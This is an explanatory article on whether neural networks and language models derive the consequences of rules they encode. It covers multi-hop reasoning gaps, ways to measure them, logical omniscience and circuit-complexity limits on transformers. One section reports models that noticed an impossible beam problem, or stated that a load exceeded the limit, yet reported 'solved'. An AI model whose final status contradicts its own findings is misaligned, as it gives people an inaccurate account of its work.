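# Whether learned models can derive the consequences of the rules they encode

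## Encoding a rule and deriving what follows from it

Deduction means drawing conclusions that must be true if the premises are true. A few general rules can settle a very large number of particular cases, including ones nobody has examined. Neural networks, the adjustable mathematical functions behind language models such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn many kinds of rules from data. A network can state a rule correctly, or predict accurately in cases the rule governs, and still fail to derive what the rule implies in a new case. Computer scientists study when this happens through proofs about what networks can compute and through experiments on small networks with controlled training data and on commercial models.

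A toy example shows what there is to work out. It uses made-up words, so that nothing outside the four lines can help:

- Every blick is a crome.
- Every crome is a dorn.
- Every dorn is an elpit.
- Ann is a blick.

Count it as one step to combine two statements into a new one. Then the following can be had:

| Steps needed | What follows |
|---|---|
| One | Ann is a crome. Every blick is a dorn. Every crome is an elpit. |
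| Two | Ann is a dorn. Every blick is an elpit. |
| Three | Ann is an elpit. |

These four statements yield six more. A chain of n such rules plus one fact yields n(n+1)/2 new statements, so 100 rules yield 5,050. Suppose someone adds a fifth statement, "Ann is not an elpit". It contradicts the other four together but none of them alone, so a reader who has not worked through the three steps may well miss the contradiction.

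A rule here is any general statement or regularity that determines what is true in particular cases. Examples include "Every dorn is an elpit", a law of motion and a provision of the tax code. A consequence is a statement or prediction that follows from the rules and facts a model holds, but that nobody gave the model. The deductive closure of a set of statements is everything that follows from them, including the statements themselves. The closure of even the four lines about Ann is infinite, because it includes endless trivial statements such as "Ann is a crome or Ann is a teapot".

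The made-up words matter because a model could answer the same question about beagles, dogs and mammals by recalling the sentence "beagles are mammals" from its training text. Researchers use the term "shortcut" for a way of reaching the right answer without making the inference being tested.

### Tokens, layers and written steps

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The software turns each token into a list of numbers, which then goes through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new numbers from those of the layer below, using fixed values called weights. After the last layer, the network produces a probability for each possible next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass and produces one output token. The software appends that token to the text and runs the network again.

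During training, the network predicts the next token in existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Repeating this over an enormous body of text produces a general-purpose model. Fine-tuning continues the process on a smaller set of examples, usually to add a skill or new information. In ordinary use the weights stay fixed, and a user supplies new information through the prompt, the text the model receives.

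A model uses the same number of layers for a hard question as for an easy one, which limits how many dependent steps it can complete in a single forward pass. It can get around this limit by writing out intermediate reasoning before its answer, which is called a chain of thought. Once the model has written "Ann is a crome", those words become input for later passes, and each pass has only a few steps left to complete. Latent reasoning is inference inside the network with no intermediate steps written out.

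Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, illustrates the difference with the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that may write out its reasoning first writes that Swift was born in 1989, then that Camilo José Cela won in 1989, then the answer. A model told to answer immediately has to produce "Camilo José Cela" without writing the intermediate steps. Evans calls this out-of-context reasoning, in which a model draws a conclusion from facts it learned in training, when neither the facts nor the reasoning steps are in the prompt. The term is narrower than latent reasoning, which also covers silent inference from facts in the prompt. Some of the inference may also happen during training. A network that trains on many scattered facts may learn the pattern behind them as a compact way of storing them, and can then describe a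 pattern that no training document stated.

Evans concedes that it is often uncertain whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or recalled it. The Swift question is a reasonable test only because probably no one had written down that pairing.

### Three ways of holding a rule

A model can encode a rule in three ways. The rule may be text in the prompt, as when a user pastes in the four lines about Ann. It may be stored in the weights because the model trained on documents containing those lines. Or it may be implicit in the model's accurate predictions. For example, a network could train on thousands of records of individuals, none of which contains the sentence "every blick is a crome", and learn to predict "crome" whenever a record includes "blick".

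Success in one of these ways is poor evidence of success in another. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compares giving the same model (Gemini 1.5 Flash, now an old one) the same facts in the prompt and through fine-tuning. In one dataset, about fictional celebrities, the training text gives a name and then a description (Daphne Barrington is the director of "A Journey Through Time"). The test gives the description and asks for the name. With the whole dataset in the prompt, the model picked the right name nearly every time. After plain fine-tuning on the same sentences, it was almost never right, which is worse than guessing among the four names offered.

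The near-zero score reflects a learned bias towards wrong names as well as a missing inference, because the fine-tuned model always preferred names that had come at the end of other training sentences, whatever the description. The prompt had a smaller lead on comparisons between nonsense creatures ("femp are more dangerous than glon"), and fine-tuning alone produced some correct reversals where the facts belonged to a larger set of related facts. Still, the prompt did better overall. Fine-tuning a network on a sentence does not store a copy that the network can use as freely as text in its prompt.

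A model can predict accurately without having a rule that can be stated. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, start from Johannes Kepler, who condensed two decades of Tycho Brahe's planetary observations into three laws. A clever stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records, by abbreviating recurring terms, without learning anything about planets. Queloz and Beckmann expect a system trained only for predictive accuracy to drift towards "opaque understanding", in which strong predictions come from internal workings too complicated to read or pass on. Their philosophical argument describes a tendency and does not settle what any given network contains, but it does explain why a network's accuracy on planets does not establish what it would predict for a comet.

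Another reason for caution, a mathematical one, is that a network can have a small average error and still get some inputs wrong. György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) contrast two standards for a learner in *Beyond Statistical Learning*. Ordinary training aims for a small average error, E[ℓ(Z, θ)], where ℓ(z, θ) is the error that a network with weights θ makes on an example z, and the examples Z are drawn from some distribution. Exact learning requires a small error on the worst possible input. If errors count as 1 and correct answers as 0, a network that is wrong on one input in a million has an average error of 0.000001 and a worst-case error of 1. A rule such as "every A is a B" has no exceptions, so a network that has truly acquired it should meet the stricter standard.

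György and colleagues prove that good average performance doesn't guarantee that a learner has learned the rule, even in the very simple task of finding the coefficients of a linear rule over strings of zeros and ones. The learner will pick up a shortcut instead unless someone tailors both the learner and the training distribution to the task or supplies an extremely large number of examples. They argue from this that researchers who want reliable deduction should give up average performance as the goal. The theorem supports their warning about average performance more strongly than their proposal to abandon it. György and colleagues grant that newer models often fix the failures that earlier papers reported, but they doubt that the fixes are fundamental.

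### Logical omniscience

Philosophers studied a version of this problem long before language models existed. Epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, usually represents what a person knows using possible worlds, or ways things might be. The person knows a statement if it is true in every world consistent with their information. This definition has the awkward result that anyone who knows the premises of a valid argument also counts as knowing its conclusion, because the conclusion is true in every world where the premises are true. In symbols, where Kp means "the person knows that p", Kp and K(p → q) together imply Kq.

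Under the standard definition of knowledge in epistemic logic, finite agents know every truth of logic and every theorem, however remote, of any axioms they accept. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience (*Epistemic Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2019). Jaakko Hintikka, whose 1962 book founded modern epistemic logic, recognized from the start that someone who knows p "may fail to see that p entails q", particularly if both are complicated.

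One repair is to distinguish implicit from explicit knowledge. Anyone who accepts the four lines about Ann knows implicitly that she is an elpit, but knows it explicitly only if some further condition holds, such as being aware of the statement. This distinction removes the absurdity, but it does little to identify which implicit knowledge a given reasoner will make explicit.

A second repair, algorithmic knowledge, suits machines better. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) compares it with three other approaches. The agent has a procedure that takes a statement and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and the agent knows the statement exactly when the procedure returns "Yes". For example, a codebreaker might have a very large number that is the product of two primes. The primes follow from the number by arithmetic alone, so on the possible-worlds definition the codebreaker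 already knows them. On the algorithmic definition the codebreaker does not know them, because no procedure available to the codebreaker finds them.

A network fits this definition closely because it is a procedure that runs on a limited budget. The same weights might return "Yes" to "Is Ann an elpit?" when the model can write out its steps, and fail when it has only one forward pass. One difference is that Halpern and Pucella pay special attention to sound procedures, whose "Yes" can always be trusted, and a language model can't be assumed to be sound. Klassen, McIlraith and Levesque (2015) similarly remark in *Towards Tractable Inference for Resource-Bounded Agents* that one can't tell what knowledge a stored body of statements provides without specifying the kind of reasoning used with it.

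No finite reasoner, human or machine, holds the deductive closure of its rules, so it is unsurprising that a model doesn't. The useful questions are which consequences a model derives, under which conditions, and with how much computation or how many written steps. An error rate alone is not enough to answer them, because on questions like the one about Ann it combines several different faults.

### Three failures that look alike

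Suppose a model wrongly says that Ann is not an elpit. It may lack one of the rules, it may have all of them but fail to combine them, or it may reach the right conclusion, perhaps even write it down, and then give an answer that ignores it. The final answer alone doesn't show which of these happened, and each has a different remedy. A model that lacks a rule needs more information. A model that fails to combine the rules needs room to write out its reasoning, or a different kind of training. If the model reaches the right conclusion but doesn't use it in its answer, changing the form of the request may help.

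Follow-up questions such as "Is every dorn an elpit?" test whether the model has each rule. If it answers all of them correctly but still fails on Ann, the inference is the more likely cause. A wrong answer does not prove that the rule is missing, because the model may hold the rule but be unable to state it when asked. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports strong evidence of what it calls hidden knowledge, facts that a model encodes in its weights but does not express in its outputs.

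A problem from structural mechanics shows how similar the faults can look. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, describe a loaded beam resting on a bed that can push it up but cannot pull it down. Under the stated loads the left end must lift by 3.49 mm. The problem nevertheless reports a gauge reading of 2.84 mm downward at that end, which the mechanics rules out. Each model had to finish with a status, "solved" or "cannot solve". GPT-6-Astra, from OpenAI, calculated the uplift, pointed to the contradiction and reported "cannot solve". Three Anthropic models reported "solved", each by a different path:

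- Fable 5.1 wrote that the gauge reading was inconsistent with the model of the beam, set the reading aside and answered the corrected problem.
- Sonnet 5 compared the reading with the question of contact and got it backwards, taking the reading as proof that the end had stayed down.
- Haiku 4.5 never questioned the reading and built its answer on it.

Software that reads only the status receives the same word from all three. A person who reads Fable 5.1's full reply learns about the contradiction, so little has gone wrong for that reader. Haiku 4.5's reply does not show whether the model did not know the mechanics or did not apply them.

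Testing the steps separately can show which one fails. Yang and Wang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, did this with beams loaded to known percentages above or below the point of collapse, and with spinning disks, which burst above a certain speed. Opus 5, another Anthropic model, correctly answered all ten questions that asked only for the physical limit, either a beam's collapse load or a disk's burst speed. It also solved all 20 of the possible beams, but it rejected only one of the 20 impossible ones. In one case the load factor was 2.211 against a limit of about 1.701. Opus 5 stated that the load exceeded the limit, then gave a bending moment for a state that cannot exist and reported "solved". Yet when it was asked only whether the load or speed was feasible, on a new set of designs, it rejected every impossible design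 and none of the possible ones. The model evidently had the rule and could derive the consequence, but usually did not act on it when asked for a full answer.

Ambiguous wording explains part of the effect. The original wording left one assumption about the beam's middle support unstated, and under a more generous assumption 14 of the 20 impossible beams become possible. But when Yang and Wang stated the assumption, Opus 5 still accepted 16 of 20. Its successor, Opus 5.5, rejected all 20 of the original impossible beams, so the fault is not general among current models.

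Written reasoning also seems to help models act on their correct judgments. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) compares whether a model correctly judges that a task needs an outside tool with whether it then calls the tool. On tasks that require a tool, the instruction-following version of Qwen3-235B was right in judgment and wrong in action more often than the reverse, by 42.58 percentage points. For the version that reasons in writing first, the difference was 1.96 points.

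Evidence from inside a network is harder to interpret. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B on 400 short patient cases, 144 of which described a medical hazard. The model's replies flagged 65 of the 144 (45%). They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the network's internal numbers as input, to separate hazardous cases from harmless ones. Given a random case of each kind, the probe ranked the hazardous one higher 98.2% of the time. They conclude that the model has near-perfect knowledge that it fails to use in its answers.

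The probe could score highly even if the model never derived "this patient is in danger". The probe learned from physicians' labels, so its success shows that the network contains the information needed to sort the cases, but not that the network sorted them itself. Also, a single physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, whereas 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that recognised only that physician's writing would score about 83% on the same measure.

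## How the gap between holding a rule and using it is measured

To find out whether a model can draw a consequence, researchers first have to set aside the cases in which it lacks a premise. They ask about each premise separately, keep only the cases where the model gets every premise right, and count how often it then gets the consequence wrong. If the premises are p₁ to pₖ and the consequence is c, they are estimating

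P(model fails on c | model succeeds on p₁, …, pₖ)

where the vertical bar means "given that". In the example about Ann, the premises are the four original lines and c is "Ann is an elpit".

*When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026), which tests models on scientific questions that draw on several documents, reports that in 87.3% of wrong answers the model had already received the evidence for the final answer. Because this is a share of errors, it doesn't show how often a model with the evidence goes wrong. A model that always had the evidence in its prompt would score 100% on this statistic even if it made only one mistake in a thousand questions.

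The same formula works for concepts, as in the "potemkin rate", which measures how often models misapply concepts they define correctly. It doesn't work for rules that are only implicit in a network's predictions, because there is no premise to ask about. For those rules, researchers use methods such as the inductive bias probe, in which they give the network a little new data and examine how it extrapolates.

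### The compositionality gap

Ofir Press and colleagues introduced the first widely used version of the measure in 2022. They used two-hop questions, which a model answers by combining two facts. In "When was Y's closest friend born?", the friend is the bridge entity, the unstated intermediate answer that links the facts. The compositionality gap, as they called it, is the share of questions a model gets wrong among those whose component facts it gets right. They tested the GPT-3 family on celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and found that the models consistently failed to combine facts they could state separately. The result is dated because those models are several generations old, but the measure is still in use.

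*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) extended the test to 18 tasks, such as going from a song to its artist to the artist's birth year, or adding 100 to a number and doubling the result. On four of these tasks, with models that are also old now, the gap fell from 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model tested to 39% for the largest. It was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a model of the same generation that reasons before it answers.

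The gap still appears in small recent models. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with one to two billion weights on 20 two-hop chains. Each model got at least 19 of the 20 right when asked for either fact alone, but only 11 or 12 when asked the combined question. A typical mistake was to stop at the bridge entity and answer "Denmark" when asked for the capital of Hamlet's country. With so few chains, a score of 12 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 39% and 78%. Rewording the questions also moved one model's score from 12 to 14.

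### A worked example

Suppose a model is tested on 1,000 two-hop questions. It encodes both facts needed for 800 of them and answers 480 of those 800 correctly. The gap is the share of the 800 that it gets wrong, which is 320/800, or 40%.

The other 200 questions are excluded because a wrong answer to them isn't evidence of a failed inference. Dividing the 320 failures by all 1,000 questions would give 32%, and would make a model look better at inference because it knew fewer facts. The excluded questions are still worth examining. *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?* (2026) finds correct two-hop answers that don't rest on correct answers to the sub-questions, which suggests that some models reach the answer in another way.

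The model may also have produced some of the 480 successes without combining the two facts. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, test for this by deleting the subject of the first fact. One of their questions is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They replace her name with "the person" and check whether the model still outputs "United States". If it does, the original answer may have been a guess based on which countries often host the Olympics.

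Suppose that 80 of the 480 correct answers survive the deletion. There are then three ways to treat them:

| Treatment of the 80 answers | Correct | Counted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept them as successes | 480 | 800 | 40% |
| Leave them out | 400 | 720 | 44% |
| Count them as failures | 400 | 800 | 50% |

Yang and colleagues leave out the cases that survive the deletion. That seems right, since the model could have guessed in those cases, though it may have made the inference anyway.

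Unreliable recall, by contrast, makes the gap look too big. A model that answers a factual question correctly once may not do so every time. If it recalls each fact 95% of the time, and its lapses are independent, it recalls both facts on about 90% of the questions (0.95² ≈ 0.90). Even a model that combined facts perfectly would therefore fail on about 10% of them, so recall failures account for about 10 points of the original 40-point gap. Longer chains make this worse. With ten facts, the same model would show a 40-point gap, because 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

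Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Composition Collapse*, using questions about the dates and order of historical events. They asked each component question and also required the model to answer several rewordings of every fact consistently and correctly. This requirement lowered the failure rate by 2.5 to 9.8 points, depending on the model, and excluded 15–44% of the cases that the usual method would have counted.

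Recall noise played a minor part in the results. Three of the models tested knew the facts almost equally well, with stability scores between 87.7% and 89.9%. On questions that combined two facts, one failed in 0 of 17 cases, another in 3 of 25 and the third in 9 of 19. The samples are small, but recall is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

### Controls and the errors they prevent

Testing models on invented facts is the surest way to rule out memorised answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small network from scratch on arbitrary symbols, so they knew exactly which facts and combinations were in its training data. The network learned the single facts but stayed near chance on some kinds of new combination. The drawback of invented facts is that researchers have to supply them to existing models through training or the prompt,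 and the method they use can affect the result.

Researchers who prefer real facts can remove questions whose subject and answer occur together in text. Deleting the subject does not catch every shortcut. In the Johansson question, for example, a model could connect her name to "United States" without using the year 1984, because she is American and the two appear together in many documents. Yang and colleagues therefore searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose subject and answer never appeared in the same one. This and their other filters left 7,232 questions out of roughly 100,000.

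They also checked the 8,693 questions that Press and colleagues had used against a single public collection of documents. For 7,415 of them (85.3%), the subject and the answer appeared together in at least one document. A shared document makes a shortcut possible but doesn't prove that any model took it. Stronger evidence is that models scored about three times higher on a set of questions with no protection against shortcuts than on the filtered questions, although both sets had the same mix of question types.

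Filtering leaves 7,232 questions, 6,975 of which have a year as the bridge entity, so an average over the whole set mostly reflects results on that type of question.

A chance baseline keeps lucky guesses from counting as inferences, which matters most for yes-or-no questions. If a model gets 60% of them right and guesses whenever it can't work out the answer, it worked out only 20% and guessed the other 80%, getting half of those right. The gap is therefore 80%, although the raw score makes it look like 40%. Yang and colleagues avoided yes-or-no questions for this reason.

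Putting the premises in the prompt rules out forgotten facts as the explanation for a wrong answer. Yu and colleagues tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, this way, using invented facts about family relations, positions and numbers. The model answered all the component questions correctly in only 36 of 165 cases. The failure rates for the separate tasks imply 28 wrong final answers in those 36 cases, or 78%, although Yu and colleagues give the overall rate as 88.9%. By either figure, this small and fairly old model usually failed in those cases, even though the prompt contained every fact it needed. This kind of test measures how well a model uses text in its prompt, which can differ a lot from how well it uses facts stored in its weights, as the earlier comparison of prompting and fine-tuning showed.

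Paired problems detect a model that gives the same answer whatever the input. The two problems in a pair differ in one fact, which changes the correct answer. For example, one version might say "Ann is a blick" and the other "Ann is a florp", and both ask whether the rules make Ann an elpit. A model that always says yes gets half of the questions right but never both questions in a pair. Random guessing gets both right in a quarter of pairs on average. Tests of whether models notice flawed inputs also pair a solvable problem with a "flawed twin", in which one changed value makes the problem impossible to solve.

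### Missing knowledge and failed application

Exam questions usually differ in many ways at once. If a model does worse on questions that take more reasoning, the reason may be that those questions also require rarer knowledge. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, dealt with this by writing sets of Korean multiple-choice questions that rely on the same knowledge but make it harder to apply. They call such a set a ladder, and it has three levels:

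- At level 1, the question states outright that the case meets the condition of the rule.
- At level 2, one rule applies, but the model has to infer from the details that the case meets its condition.
- At level 3, two or more rules could plausibly apply, and the model has to decide which one does.

One ladder of questions is about ways to recover fire-starting liquids from burnt debris. The correct answer is always adsorption, in which vapour from the liquid sticks to the surface of charcoal. In the level 1 question, charcoal hangs above the debris. The level 2 question describes only small black granules in a metal mesh. The level 3 question names activated carbon but adds a hot water bath, droplets under the lid and a vial of solvent, which suggest other methods.

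A.X K1, a Korean model, correctly recalled what each method was but still got the level 3 question wrong, choosing the method that samples the air above the debris. When the prompt supplied the definitions, it switched to solvent extraction, which is also wrong. It chose adsorption, the correct answer, only when the prompt also explained how to decide between the methods.

Kim and colleagues gave the 30 complete ladders to three Korean models and had GPT-5.4 sort the wrong answers by cause. Application failures, in which the model brings up the relevant knowledge but misapplies it, made up 37.3% of the wrong answers at level 1, 60.0% at level 2 and 76.9% at level 3. The share of knowledge failures fell from 41.8% at level 1 to 14.3% at level 3. These are again shares of errors, so they don't show how often each kind of failure occurs.

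Supplying the knowledge gives a more direct measure. Kim and colleagues tested eight models on 287 new questions, 209 of them at level 3. They first gave no help, then added three statements of the relevant knowledge, and finally added statements about how that knowledge applies. With the knowledge alone, seven of the eight models scored between 83.3% and 100% at level 2, but between 62.7% and 94.3% at level 3. For those seven, then, 5.7% to 37.3% of the level 3 questions remained wrong with the knowledge in the prompt. Four of the models show the range:

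| Model | Wrong at level 3, no help | With knowledge | With knowledge and how it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16 of 209 | 12 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 38 of 209 | 22 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5 | 65 of 209 | 40 | 26 |
| Solar Open | 150 of 209 | 78 | 48 |

All four could reason before answering, so these failures are not just the result of having to answer immediately. The improvement in the last column is less informative than it looks, because a statement about how a rule applies gives the model part of the inference.

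Only weak evidence suggests that level 3 is harder than level 2. On the 30 complete ladders, seven of the eight models did worse at level 3, and GPT-6.1 Sol did equally well at both. Only A.X K1's difference was statistically significant, even without correcting for running eight tests. The choice of questions may also have affected the mix of errors. Kim and colleagues started mainly from questions that at least two of the three Korean models had got wrong, and in the automatic stage they kept a new question only if a weaker model, GPT-5-nano, got it wrong.

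GPT-5.4's labels also do not cleanly separate errors of recall from errors of application. Kim and colleagues checked the labels on the original exam questions by supplying the required knowledge to two of the Korean models. This corrected 91.0% and 84.7% of the errors labelled as wrong recall, but also 75.9% and 78.9% of those labelled as stating the right rule and misjudging its scope. Many apparent failures of application therefore go away once the model has a reliable statement of the rule. The questions that stay wrong with the knowledge supplied are better evidence of failed inference than the labels are.

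### Spurious successes and spurious failures

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) warns that a model's success may be spurious if it remembered the answer or took a shortcut, and that its failure may be spurious if the set-up was artificial. In the paper's experiments, models that scored at chance when both facts they had to combine were invented often succeeded when one was a real fact from their original training, so a test using only invented facts could easily have produced a spurious failure.

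More ordinary features of a test, such as the prompt format, can also cause failures. Khandelwal and Pavlick's prompts show ten pairs of inputs and outputs and then a new input, with no description of the task. A model that sees "Heartbreak Hotel" next to "1935" has to work out that the number is Elvis Presley's year of birth. If it misreads the number as some other fact about the song, it will get the next question wrong even though it could have combined the two facts needed, who sang the song and when that singer was born. Khandelwal and Pavlick chose this format because it suited their tools for looking inside the network, and they also tried prompts with explicit instructions.

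Scoring rules can have a similar effect. Kim and colleagues counted a reply with no identifiable final answer as wrong. One model, Aya Expanse 32B, gave 134 such replies out of 861. Excluding them raises its accuracy by 4 to 11 points, depending on the level and on how much help the prompt gave.

Strict controls make a model's successes more convincing but its failures harder to interpret. If a model combines two invented facts that it learned from separate documents, it can't have remembered the answer. If it fails, the cause might be the inference or the unusual way it learned the facts. Researchers can narrow this down by relaxing one condition at a time. For example, if a model fails when it has to recall the facts from its weights but succeeds when they are in the prompt, it can evidently combine them but has trouble using what it learned in training.

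## What a network can compute in a fixed number of steps

A model with every premise in its prompt still has to combine them, and some deductions take far more work than others. Complexity theory classifies problems by how the time, memory or other resources they need grow with the length of the input. Theorists have used it to find out what a single forward pass can't do and how much written reasoning helps.

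### How hard deduction is

The easiest deductions follow a chain of links. If each thing has only one link leading from it, as in the four lines about Ann, a program only has to store its position in the chain. This takes an amount of memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length, and the problems that can be solved with so little memory form a class called L. If things can have several links, as when every blick is both a crome and a florp, the program has to find out whether any path leads to the goal. That problem is among the hardest in NL, the class of problems that a program with equally little memory could solve if it always guessed the right branch.

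Horn rules allow several conditions joined by "and", such as "if Ann is a crome and Ann is wet, then Ann is a dorn". A program can go through the rules repeatedly, adding the conclusion of each rule whose conditions it has established, until a round adds nothing new. With n possible conclusions, this takes at most n + 1 rounds. Horn inference is therefore in P, the class of problems a program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³. It is also P-complete, which means any other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. If any problem in P is inherently serial, meaning that even a huge number of processors working in parallel couldn't solve it quickly, then Horn inference is too. Most theorists believe that such problems exist.

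General propositional logic also allows "or" and "not" anywhere. Drawing a conclusion from "Ann is a blick or a florp" may require working through both cases. The obvious method is to check every combination of true and false, but 30 statements have more than a billion combinations. Deciding whether a conclusion follows from the premises is coNP-complete. A single combination that makes the premises true and the conclusion false is enough to show that the conclusion doesn't follow. Every known method for showing that a conclusion does follow takes exponential time in the worst case, and most theorists think no method can avoid this.

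### A forward pass as a shallow circuit

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has two steps. In the first, called attention, every token position takes a weighted average of numbers from itself and earlier positions. The second processes each position separately. Theorists compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, that work on ones and zeros. A circuit's depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of operations that must happen one after another.

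TC0 is the class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve when the number of gates grows at most polynomially with the input's length. The gates may include majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in 2023 that such circuits can compute anything a transformer computes in one forward pass. *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) states this result for transformers that have a fixed number of layers and, on an input of length n, use numbers of O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant multiple of log n.

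A forward pass contains a fixed number of attention steps, and a shallow circuit can calculate each weighted average, which limits what the network can compute in one pass. Making the network wider doesn't remove this limit. According to *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026), polynomial increases in width and precision only give the network more room to store intermediate values.

What this rules out depends on an unproved conjecture. The classes are nested:

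TC0 ⊆ NC1 ⊆ L ⊆ NL ⊆ P

NC1 contains the problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve when depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. Most theorists believe that TC0 is strictly smaller than NC1. If they are right, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can, in one pass, evaluate every nested true-or-false formula, follow every chain of links listed in arbitrary order, or perform Horn inference in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) draws the same conclusion about evaluating tree-shaped expressions.

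These limits apply to inputs of unlimited size. A network with enough layers can handle chains of three steps, or of any other fixed number. Some tasks that look serial can also be done in parallel. The survey *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists the addition of long numbers among the things fixed-depth transformers cannot compute. This is a mistake, since addition is well within TC0. People learn to pass carries leftwards one column at a time, but a circuit can find them all at once. A column receives a carry exactly when some column to its right has digits that sum to 10 or more and every column in between sums to at least 9, so the circuit can check every pair of columns simultaneously.

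### How far a chain can reach in a few layers

Links can be joined in parallel too. Suppose a prompt contains eight rules, "every A is a B", "every B is a C" and so on up to "every H is an I". If each layer joins neighbouring stretches of the chain, three layers are enough to connect A to I:

| Layer | Connections made | Steps covered by each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to C, C to E, E to G, G to I | 2 |
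| 2 | A to E, E to I | 4 |
| 3 | A to I | 8 |

Adding one link per layer would take seven layers. With doubling, L layers can reach 2ᴸ steps, so seven layers are enough for a chain of 100 and ten for a chain of 1,000. A network with a fixed number of layers still has a longest chain it can handle, as the TC0 result suggests, but with dozens of layers that chain could be very long.

The table leaves out some work that a transformer has to do first. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules*, analyse a simplified transformer in which the tokens of each link are separate and information moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. The first attention step goes on bringing the two ends of each link together. They prove that the largest number of steps S that L attention layers can cover satisfies

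2^(L−1) − 1 ≤ S ≤ (3^(L−1) − 1)/2

Three layers therefore reach three or four steps instead of eight, and five layers reach between 15 and 40. The network can reach the lower figure whatever order the links come in. It can reach the higher figure only if the order lets a position join its own stretch of chain to the stretches on both sides at once, tripling its length.

Tian and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer on such chains and tested it on links that were not in the training data. It solved every three-step problem, but only 46.1% of four-step problems and 25.1% of five-step problems. Their theory predicts that the network can solve a four-step problem only if the third link appears in the prompt after both the second and the fourth. The network solved about 90% of four-step problems in that order and about 20% in other orders. This effect of order is better evidence for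 the theory than the overall decline, because general difficulty would not explain why the same four links are easy in one order and hard in another. The formula covers only networks that work by matching adjacent positions and identical tokens.

Extra layers have a similar effect when the links branch. For any k of at least 3, Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, construct a transformer with k layers that looks 1 + 2^(k−3) links ahead when choosing a branch. With three layers it looks two links ahead, and with six it looks nine ahead.

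### Combining two lists in one layer

Suppose a prompt gives the closest friend and the boss of each of n people, then asks who is the boss of Y's closest friend. Answering takes two steps, finding the friend and then finding the friend's boss. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) proves that one transformer layer can't solve this problem, called function composition, when n is large enough relative to the size of the layer.

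The proof uses communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to compute an answer when each holds part of the input. In this case, one person holds the list of bosses, and another holds the list of friends and has to answer. A single layer gathers information from both lists at once, so the answering position consults the list of bosses before it has identified the friend. The message about bosses must therefore cover every possible friend, which takes about n log₂ n bits. The layer can deliver only about H × d × p bits, where H is the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step), d is how many numbers each head produces and p is the number of bits in each number. If the message doesn't fit, two different lists of bosses produce the same message, and the layer gives a wrong answer for at least one of them. The argument doesn't apply to two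 layers, because the first can fetch the friend's name and the second can look up the boss.

*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) gives H × d × p as 57,344 for Qwen-2.5-7B, a small model from 2024. One layer of that size would reach its limit at about 4,700 people, but the whole model has 28 layers.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, extended the idea to networks with L layers that have to compose L functions in sequence. Their result doesn't rest on any unproved conjecture, which is unusual. *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision* (2024) explains that such proofs are notoriously hard because transformers with several layers can imitate kinds of circuit whose limits nobody knows how to prove. The price is that the result guarantees failure only when

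H × d × p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where n is now the length of the prompt. Kurtulush calculates that for Qwen-2.5-7B the prompt would have to be about 10^(10^34) tokens long. The theorem therefore can't explain any failure of that model on a real prompt.

### What written steps add

How much a model gains by writing out its steps depends on how the number of tokens it writes grows with the input length n. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) collects the main results. A transformer that writes only about log n tokens can solve only problems in TC0. If it may write a polynomial number, it can solve exactly the problems in P, at least in an idealised version that spreads its attention evenly over the best-matching positions. With no limit on the number of tokens, it can simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose computer.

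Applied to the deductions described above, this gives:

| Deduction, for inputs of any size | One forward pass | Polynomially many written tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Following single links | Impossible if TC0 ≠ L | Possible |
| Finding a path among branching links | Impossible if TC0 ≠ NL | Possible |
| Horn inference | Impossible if TC0 ≠ P | Possible |
| General propositional entailment | Impossible if TC0 ≠ coNP | Impossible if P ≠ NP |

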